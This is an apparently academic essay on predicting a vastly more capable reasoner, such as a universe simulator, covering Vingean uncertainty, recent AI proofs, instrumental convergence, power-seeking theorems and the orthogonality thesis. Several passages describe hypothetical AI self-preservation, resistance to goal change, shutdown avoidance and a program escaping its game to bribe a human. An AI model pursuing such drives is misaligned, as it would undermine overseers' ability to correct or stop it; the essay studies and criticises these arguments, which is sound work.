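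How well bridging works depends on how much we share with the other mind. Wittgenstein thought that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it. Cappelen and Dever are more hopeful about lions, which resemble us in many of the relevant ways. They are less hopeful about the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals and doesn't obviously keep track of the world. A simulator that can build computers must keep track of objects and causes, so in this respect it would probably be more like the lion than the ocean.

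Alien concepts could also affect moral motives, though a mind that had them could still have something close to moral concern. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. Cappelen and Dever note that we couldn't give this law to an AI that lacked the concepts of injury and harm. They suggest looking for one of the AI's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing. A simulator that had such a concept and cared about whatever fell under it might save the city without having any thought that we would translate as "these people will come to harm".

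### Understanding in principle and in time

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that no mind could understand things that humans never could. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch argues that explanation is universal in a similar way. Any creature that can create new explanations, as humans can, is a universal explainer, able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but we can make up for both with computers and other technology, so with enough time and memory we could understand whatever it understands.

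A reader of the website AskPhilosophers raises a similar objection to Nagel. The reader says that nine-year-olds are very clever and may fail to understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism only because they haven't had the time and information. The reader asks whether someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain forever, and went on learning, would really never understand them.

The weak point is the step from computing to understanding. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program by hand and have no idea what it was thinking about. Deutsch could reply that the clerk is only following instructions but could also learn to explain the program. That reply assumes that every explanation can be broken into pieces that a human can grasp and put back together. Nobody has shown this, and Edward's chess example casts doubt on it.

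Even if Deutsch is right, a task that is possible in principle can take far too long in practice. Suppose both players in the chess game have 30 legal moves at every turn. A forced checkmate in four takes up to seven turns, four by the winner and three by the loser, so there are 30⁷ or about 22 billion sequences. A child who checked one every second without resting would need almost 700 years. An explanation makes the task far shorter. If the winner tells the child which move to play in each position, the child has to check only the loser's replies, which leaves 30³ or 27,000 sequences and takes seven and a half hours.

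A slower mind can therefore catch up with a faster one if the faster mind explains itself and the slower one has time. The people in the threatened city may get no explanation and may not have enough time, since they need to know what the simulator will do before the earthquake. If it thinks a million times as fast as they do, following one day of its reasoning would take them more than 2,700 years. Deutsch would advise them to use computers, but every computer in a simulated universe runs on the simulator's hardware. If the simulator uses more computing power for its decision than it gives to their computers, they can't reproduce its reasoning before it finishes.

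### Which grade the argument needs

Alien goals are enough to support conclusion (6), that we have no reason to expect a simulator to have human moral motives. The simulator that wants bends in its rivers is easy to understand but has no compassion. Calling the simulator incomprehensible adds nothing to the case for (6) and invites Davidson's objection.

Alien goals alone would not establish conclusion (4), that we cannot predict a simulator's choices, because we might find out what the goals are. If a simulator were wholly unintelligible, we could not predict what it did, but we would also have no reason to say that it made choices. The best case for (4) therefore rests on a mind that is partly beyond us, with concepts that we can match only roughly and trains of thought too long for us to follow in time. A simulator could easily have such a mind, and we would probably get many of its particular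 choices wrong. But it doesn't follow that we could predict nothing it did, since we can expect a chess master to beat us even when we can't follow the master's reasoning.

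## Predicting a better reasoner whose goal is known

Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a better reasoner will do while being fairly sure that it will achieve its goal. Someone playing a chess master, for example, is unsure which moves the master will make but fairly sure that the master will win.

Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to believe that once minds greater than ours exist, the world will pass beyond our understanding. This is close to conclusion (4), that we cannot predict a simulator's choices. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, quotes Vinge but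 defends the narrower claim that we can't predict exactly what a better reasoner will do, but can often predict the results.

### Copying the better player

Vinge's principle is that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The argument for it in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In steps it goes like this:

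1. Suppose you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. Then on each of your own turns you could ask what Deep Blue would do in your place, and do that.
3. So you would play as well as Deep Blue.
4. But you don't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves.

You might still predict most of Deep Blue's moves. If you capture its queen and it can safely capture yours in return, you can be nearly certain that it will. But someone who foresaw nine moves in ten would miss four in a game of 40, and those four might decide the game.

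A reader of the Arbital entry objects that you could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pen and paper. Anyone patient enough to do this could also play as well as Deep Blue, only very slowly, so the copying argument still holds. The reader concludes that the principle holds only under a time limit. That seems right, but chess players and the people in the threatened city both have limited time.

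The argument is about judgement rather than power. In chess, anyone who knows the right move can make it. But someone who could predict everything a simulator would do could decide as well as the simulator whether to stop an earthquake, and still be unable to stop it. So Vinge's principle gives us no reason to think that a simulator with enormous power but ordinary judgement would be unpredictable.

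### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. This forecast is uninformative but well calibrated. Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20 moves, so the moves you rate at 5% will happen 5% of the time.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities you would give Deep Blue in the same position. If you give each of 20 possible moves a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's next move, you give each the same chance of being RandomBlue's. Your forecasts for the two players are the same in any position, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

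For example, suppose the game depends on a single turn, in which one of the 20 moves wins and the other 19 lose. Deep Blue can tell which move wins but you can't, so you give each move a 5% chance of being the one it plays. Deep Blue will certainly win, because it will play the winning move whichever one that is. RandomBlue also has a 5% chance of playing each move, but it draws its move without regard to which one wins, so it will win one time in 20.

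The difference depends on your limits as a chess player. If you could follow every line of play to the end, you would know the winning move and assign it a probability of 100%. RandomBlue draws its moves from your forecast, so it would play the winning move too.

Unlikely moves make the contrast sharper. Suppose Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and you think there is only a 2% chance that this wins. If it does win, Deep Blue will see that and play it 95% of the time. If it doesn't, Deep Blue will play it by mistake one time in a thousand. When Deep Blue goes ahead and sacrifices its queen, the probability that the move wins is

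P(wins | played) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98) ≈ 0.95

You thought the move was almost certainly bad, and now you think it is almost certainly good, merely because Deep Blue chose it. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above all the others, including the one you thought best, so when its choice surprises you, a better judge of the position disagrees with you. RandomBlue will also sacrifice its queen about 2% of the time, but it is equally likely to do so whether or not the move wins. The probability that the move wins therefore stays at 2%, and you have probably gained a queen without losing anything in return.

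### What the forecast requires

You need to know the goal. If someone secretly reversed Deep Blue's goal, so that it played to lose, its surprising moves would be surprisingly bad ones, and your confident forecast of defeat would be wrong. (Reasoning about an agent whose goal we don't know is a separate and harder problem.)

The agent must also be competent at the task. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov won an earlier match 4–2 in 1996, although Deep Blue was trying to win then too. Similarly, suppose a beginner sacrifices a queen. If the beginner would play such a sacrifice 10% of the time when it wins and 2% of the time when it loses, the same calculation raises the probability that the move wins from 2% to only 9%.

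Some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of predicting the path of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball precisely enough to predict its path beyond that. A being running a simulation might escape this limit inside the simulation, because it could look up the ball's exact position, or run the game once to see what happens and then start again, but it would still face the limit in its own world.

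Finally, the domain must be complex enough that it's possible to play better than we do. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence can only draw against a child who has learned the basic strategy. The copying argument fails at its last step here, because the child already plays perfectly. The child may not know which corner the superintelligence will start in, but that won't help it win.

This exception is narrow, because the game must also be closed to outside influence, and the computer running even a simple game is part of a very complicated world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

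Great power can instead make a problem simpler. Human engineers who wanted to save the threatened city would need an ingenious plan, which we might fail to guess. A simulator could cancel the earthquake. If we knew that it wanted to save the city with the least effort, we might predict its actions more accurately than the engineers'.

Unpredictable behavior also isn't enough to show great intelligence. Arbital points out that a program can surprise us by searching among options that people find hard to think about, even if it is less capable than we are overall. The people in the city therefore can't conclude that the simulator is wise just because its conduct baffles them.

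### Success and side effects

Arbital also gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. If you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't recognise it as a solution, because they lack the physics to see why it works. But if they knew that the person who drew it was competent and wanted to cool the house, they could still expect the house to end up cool, and could check by walking in.

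People who know only that a machine is meant to cool the house can predict the temperature indoors and very little else. They would have no reason to expect the noise, or the hot air blowing into the street. The people who introduced some of the early refrigerants didn't foresee that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

This problem is easy to miss in chess because only the result matters. You can expect Deep Blue to checkmate you without knowing whether you will still have your rooks, and you won't care about the rooks once you've lost. People in a simulation would care a great deal about things the simulator treats as incidental.

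Suppose they know that the simulator wants to finish its study of their economy. They can expect the economy to survive, but the simulator could ensure that in several ways. It could cancel the earthquake or move everyone out of the city first. It could also let the city collapse and then restore it from a copy saved a month earlier, so that everyone lost a month of memories and couples who had met in that month became strangers. All of these might serve the study equally well. A better reasoner will probably think of more such methods than we can, so even if we become more confident that it will succeed, we may be no better at predicting what happens to things outside its goal.

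### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Mathematicians met unfamiliar reasoning of this kind on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published solutions and partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed.

Each puzzle involves colouring thousands of points from a fixed palette. Each rule links two points, and the colour of either one determines the colour the other must have. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find one easily, because each choice forces the next. The conjecture states that, with a large enough palette, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring obeys more than 1%. It makes the same claim for any other pair of percentages,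 however close to 100 and 0. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a large class, which includes many that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reactions, including that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code" and is "some alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing down a colour with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal cheating. Moshkovitz recognised neither of the codes she might have expected, and still thought a proof using a more natural one might exist.

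The proof as a whole is less alien than this suggests. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, finds a new device at its centre, which adds noise to the code. The noise almost never changes what an honest reader of the code would read, but any sufficiently large set of linear measurements will detect it at least one time in eight. Three researchers had proposed a more complicated test for the same purpose in 2018, but couldn't combine it with the rest of a proof. The model kept the simpler test and changed the noise. Most of the rest of the model's proof is human work, including a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra.

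This is a mild version of the alien concepts that Cappelen and Dever describe, and people are already finding ways to understand it. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but when she asked another OpenAI model what the noise device does, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a clearer version of the proof and got one. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite mathematicians to help rewrite OpenAI's papers.

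So part of the strangeness was bad writing. Similarly, the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 may contain no idea that humans couldn't follow, even if it is unreadable. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, but that Levent Alpöge, who produced it with Claude, thinks most of that is unnecessary.

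The Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. People could therefore know that the conjecture was true before anyone understood why. As Gasarch notes, they must still check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee of physicists doing this for another of OpenAI's proofs. Such a check is usually far easier than finding or following the proof, but only someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to be can do it.

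The case differs from chess in that hardly anyone predicted the success. Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, at first thought a message hinting at a proof was a joke, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). In January 2026 Gasarch had expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years. Knowing that the model was trying to solve a problem wouldn't have helped much. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts its record at 372 out of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, so failure was the better prediction for any one of them. We can be confident that Deep Blue will win because we have seen how it does against players like us, but nobody had a comparable record for the model on this conjecture.

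Nobody had asked for the proof. Xie found in OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning that the conjecture came up as a step towards answering a different question, about how well a standard approximation method can perform. The proof was a welcome side effect, but nobody could have predicted it from the goal.

The proof gives some support to premise 2, that great powers make a being's reasoning unlike ours, since a very capable reasoner arrived at an idea that an expert found alien. The support is limited because the model learned mathematics from humans, and a simulator may not have. The proof is not evidence about moral motives, since either a kind or a cruel mathematician could have written it.

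The people in the threatened city would also have nothing like Lean. If they couldn't follow the simulator's plan, they would have no way to check it before the earthquake and could rely on it only if they already knew that the simulator was trying to save them.

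## Predicting a reasoner whose goal is unknown

The people in the threatened city probably don't know what the simulator wants or how it reasons. They could still predict some of its behavior if agents with very different goals tend to take the same steps to reach them.

The online entry *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of an explorer who lands on a distant planet and finds a structure of giant metal pipes crossed by high-voltage superconducting cables. The explorer can't tell what the structure is for, but can tell that someone built it. Whether builders want cars or computers, they need to move materials and energy, and strong pipes and efficient cables are good ways to do it.

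The explorer lives under the same physics as the builders, but we don't know the physics of a simulator's world. We couldn't expect to find cables there, only things that would be useful under almost any physics.

### Means that serve most ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any efficient goal-directed system will tend to acquire the same few sub-goals, whatever its main goal is. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: to become more efficient, to keep its goal from changing, to gain resources, and to avoid destruction or shutdown. Nobody has to program these in. A simulator whose goal is to put as many bends as possible in its rivers can't add any after it is switched off, and it would add fewer if its goal were changed to straight rivers, so it has a reason to prevent both. With more computers, it could simulate more rivers and so make more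 bends.

Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012 and gave it its usual form. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives his list of these goals as self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

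An agent can want all of these only as means to other goals, and some agents would hardly want them at all. The *Instrumental convergence* entry describes an agent that wants to affect the world as little as possible and has a task it can finish with limited effort. Such an agent would probably take only what the task required.

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that a philosopher may reasonably think becoming a billionaire isn't worth the time it would take, even though the money would help with most of her goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what else it wants, which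 we are assuming we don't know. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing answers support the more alarming versions of the thesis.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent behaves optimally, meaning no other way of choosing actions would get it more reward.

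Suppose the agent can end up in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and will stay there for good. The rewards for the four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but we don't know which state has which. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18.

The general theorem works in the same way. For any reward function, we can reshuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. If part of one set of final outcomes matches a smaller set once we swap some states, and neither set overlaps with the agent's remaining options, then at least as many of the reshuffled functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with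 no way out.

They also define the power an agent has in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over all the reward functions we think the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state in which the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

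These results are about perfect agents in simple worlds. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would take resources from others.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled ones. If the agent in the example values shutdown most, it will shut itself down, and the other 18 assignments make no difference. They would matter only if the agent could just as easily have had any of them.

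Thorstad also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With 100 such states and the three others from the example, the best state is in Dreamland under 100 of every 103 assignments, or 97%. If we trust this count, we can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see all 100 states as much the same, we can't predict what it will do about shutdown by counting states either.

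I find this objection convincing. The same problem arose when we spread belief evenly over "kind", "cruel" and "indifferent", and the answer depended on how finely we divided the possibilities. The objection weakens Omohundro's informal argument less, because a supply of energy is useful for many goals however we count states.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we pick at random. Our estimate of how much she likes a world is the same for every possible world. We think she is as likely to like a world more than this estimate as to like it less by the same amount, and learning how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others. She chooses whatever has the highest expected value for her.

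Given any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one act is to seize all the world's resources and the other is to take up gardening. Gallow finds only three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose an act the more predictable its results are. (This result also assumes that our uncertainty about her desire for each world follows the same bell curve.)
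- **Keeping her desires.** In many simple decisions, though not in all, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- **More choices later.** Other things being equal, she is more likely to choose an act that allows her further choices.

The bias towards predictable acts arises because an uncertain act might lead to some worlds that appeal to Sia and others that don't, so its expected value is usually middling. An act that leads to one world for certain is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small, as in one of Gallow's examples, where three acts have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best. No act ever has less than a 25% chance when there are three, or 12.5% when there are four.

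Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, A and B, and that changing her desires now would make her choose A. She will change them only if she prefers "change and get A" to both "keep and get A" and "keep and get B". If we draw the strength of her desire for each of the three outcomes from the same distribution, the chance of this is one in three.

The bias towards later choices has a similar explanation. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, she takes today's only if she likes it best of the ten. But this is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

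Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, greater intelligence or more resources, and calls the convergence thesis "mostly false". In an online discussion, Gallow says that Sia is biased towards plans for gaining power because there are more of them, but biased against them because their results are less predictable. Gallow says it is hard to tell which bias is stronger.

Tarsney (2025) defends more of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which treats power as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one machine offers tea or coffee and another also offers water, a customer with random tastes will like water best one time in three and pick the second machine. Otherwise the customer picks either at random, so the second machine is chosen two times in three. If two machines both offer all three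 drinks, but one serves the wrong drink 1% of the time and the other 40%, every customer with any preference among the drinks will pick the more reliable one, and would even run a small risk to get to it.

Tarsney and Gallow can both be right because they make different assumptions about what the agent cares about. Tarsney's customer cares only about the drink, but Gallow's Sia may also care about how she gets it. For her, the same drink from two machines counts as two different outcomes, so neither machine offers everything the other does. Similarly, an agent that most wants to calculate digits of π might hate to interrupt its work to gather resources, even if they would let it calculate more digits later. I think Tarsney's assumption fits better when the agent has a goal out in the world, such as one about bends in rivers, and Gallow's fits better when we know nothing about the agent's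 goal.

Even on Tarsney's account, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

The people in the city might hope to work out the simulator's goal by watching what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching is not enough if we don't know how well the agent reasons. Consider two simulators:

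- Simulator A wants the city to survive and always chooses the best means to its ends.
- Simulator B wants the city to perish and always chooses the worst means to its ends.

Both cancel the earthquake, and they will go on acting alike in every other situation. Armstrong and Mindermann write p for an agent's way of reasoning, R for its goal, and p(R) for the behaviour that results. They define −p as the reasoning that treats any goal as p would treat its opposite, so

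(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A is only slightly simpler than B, because describing B takes just two more minus signs. An even simpler explanation may be that the simulator has no goal and follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, in any reasonable language for measuring simplicity, explanations like these are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. To choose between them, we need a further assumption about how the agent reasons or what it wants, and we can't get that assumption from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so humans must share some assumptions of this kind.

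Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. If we assume the simulator is largely rational, we can rule out B. This seems reasonable, because B would need great skill to find the worst means every time, and it is hard to see how evolution or an engineer would produce such a mind.

A rational simulator could still have any of several goals. It may have saved the city for the people's sake or only to finish its economic study. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know its motives, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the city will survive, since A and B do exactly the same thing.

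### Old behaviour and new conditions

A record of behaviour is most useful if it tells us what the agent will do in conditions we haven't yet seen. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers for the machine learning conference ICML, work out how far it can do so. They assume that:

- the agent acts on a model of what causes what;
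- in the conditions we have observed, the model is right about the effects of every decision;
- the agent chooses whatever it expects to give the best result;
- we know what it counts as a good result, and have data on the results of each decision.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to recover. The data look like this:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
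| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Poor | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure good. We can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment, even though treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. Patients with poor blood pressure may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how they live, and we don't know how the AI expects them to respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. It might expect none or all of them to recover with a given treatment. So it might expect anything from 40% to 100% of all patients to recover with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0. It could therefore think treatment 1 is better by up to 80 percentage points or worse by up to 40.

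For a case like this, we can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0 only if

P₁(good, recovers) + P₀(good, doesn't recover) > 1

P₁ is the share of all patients who have good blood pressure and recover with treatment 1, and P₀ is the share who have good blood pressure and don't recover with treatment 0. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure and the recovery rates stayed the same, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, which is above 1, so we could rule out treatment 0. The more common the new condition was in the old data, the more we can learn from the data. The bound is also exact, because whenever the sum is 1 or less, some model that fits all the data would make treatment 0 at least as good a choice.

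Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments can narrow the range of decisions a reasoner might make. But if we know that something has changed but not how, we can't rule out any decision, no matter how much data we have.

The AI's choice is also harder to predict if it privately aims at something other than recovery. If it counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes by its own standard, it could believe treatment 1 is worse by up to 64 points instead of 40. If we know nothing about how its standard relates to recovery, we cannot use the data to predict its choice. We also cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes it is treating people fairly, in the sense that they would have fared just as well had they belonged to a different group. But behaviour does set some limits on how much harm the agent believes it is causing.

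### A simulator with nothing left to gain

Instrumental convergence is mainly about gaining and keeping power, and a simulator may already have all the power it can use. Suppose an agent can move immediately to any of n states and stay there, and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues' definition gives this agent a power of n/(n + 1). Going from one state to two raises its power by 1/6, but going from 100 to 101 raises it by less than 1/10,000. An agent with that many options has almost no reason to seek another. The exception is an agent that can always use more power to advance its goal, such as making as many river bends as possible.

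A simulator may also have limited computing power and rivals in its own world. It would then probably try to protect its computers and avoid wasting computing power. The inhabitants of its simulation could expect it to stop them if they threatened its computers, and to stop running their universe if it found a better use for the computing power. Permanently deleting the universe would close off some options, which gives the simulator a slight reason not to, but it could keep those options by saving a copy.

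The simulator would probably have the same computers, the same goals and nearly the same options whether it cancelled the earthquake threatening the city or let it happen. Its choice therefore depends on its final goal, and we can't infer that goal from convergence.

Bellot and colleagues' bounds don't help either. The people don't know what the simulator counts as a good result, and they see what it did but not what would have followed if it had done something else. So they can't rule out any decision with certainty.

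But they can still make an ordinary forecast. If every earthquake on record has run its course, this one probably will too. This forecast requires no opinion about the simulator's goal or reasoning. Everyone in a simulated universe relies on the same kind of forecast when they expect the sun to rise, since the simulator could change the laws of nature at any time. So if we live in a simulation, conclusion (4), that we cannot predict a simulator's choices, is false when taken literally, because every day we correctly predict that the simulator will leave those laws alone. The forecast could fail if something that mattered to the simulator changed, for example if its study ended, and the people in the city might have no way of knowing.

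## Whether high intelligence can serve any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant mind could want to cure diseases, to calculate digits of π for ever, or to count the grains of sand on an island. If he is right, the people in the threatened city, who can't tell what the simulator's final goal is, can't assume that its intelligence rules out a cruel or pointless one.

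Bostrom bases his argument for the thesis mainly on his definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. That skill can serve any end, just as a driver who knows the streets can get quickly to a hospital or to a bank he plans to rob.

The thesis also draws support from Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a mind could learn every fact without acquiring any particular desire. Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent's other desires might be strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. A highly intelligent agent might lack the beliefs that motivate action. Or a mind might plan extremely well without having anything like our beliefs and desires.

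The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore highly intelligent. Similarly, a simulator might be able to run a universe even if it fell short of some higher standard of reason.

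Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) notes that Bostrom called these constraints weak in 2012 but dropped the word from his 2014 book, and argues that they exclude an enormous range of goals. They may, but that doesn't help the city, because a simulator has enough memory to hold the goal of more bends in rivers, and having that goal wouldn't make it less intelligent.

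### Possible, easy to build, or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- A superintelligence with almost any final goal could exist.
- Building one with an inhuman goal is no harder than building one with humane goals.
- The superintelligences that actually come to exist will probably have inhuman goals.

Bostrom's thesis is the first claim. He says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choosing would be easy in practice. Elsewhere in the paper he remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

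*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, criticizes people for defending the claim about possibility and then relying on a much stronger one. It reports a poll asking what the thesis implied, in which 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is possible. These polls are far too small to show what most people believe, but they suggest that the name is confusing.

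The first claim refutes the view that a mind as great as the simulator's must be kind, but not the view that it is probably kind, since unkind superintelligences might be possible but rare. Conclusion (6), that we have no reason to expect human moral motives in a simulator, requires that high intelligence doesn't make such motives much more likely. Anyone who goes further and expects the simulator to be indifferent needs the third claim.

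The second claim is less pessimistic than it sounds. If inhuman goals are no harder to build into an intelligent system than other goals, the same may be true of humane ones, and most engineers have a reason to choose humane goals because they don't want to be killed by what they build.

### The ability to question a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but more of it. They argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide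 to let the child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind that can think so far beyond the game would never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. They think any line between these two sets of thoughts is arbitrary.

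Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts, but would judge them by its current goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will nearly always keep the old one.

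Dung makes the same point more generally in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence is separate from goals, but not that it is separate from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and give perfect answers about what it ought to do, without wanting to do it. Similarly, the ability to reflect on a goal does not by itself give it a motive to change that goal.

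Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general who must keep deciding which problems matter. But a general who gives up a battle to win the war, as is usually the case, is revising an instrumental goal, and Bostrom agrees that intelligent agents would do that all the time.

An agent can also have a reason to change its final goal when the change would serve the goal it already has. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maker's mind and orders it to care about ecosystems. If it obeys, the stronger AI will create and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. The paperclip maker will obey because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions less violent cases, such as an agent that makes itself value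 keeping promises so that others will trust it.

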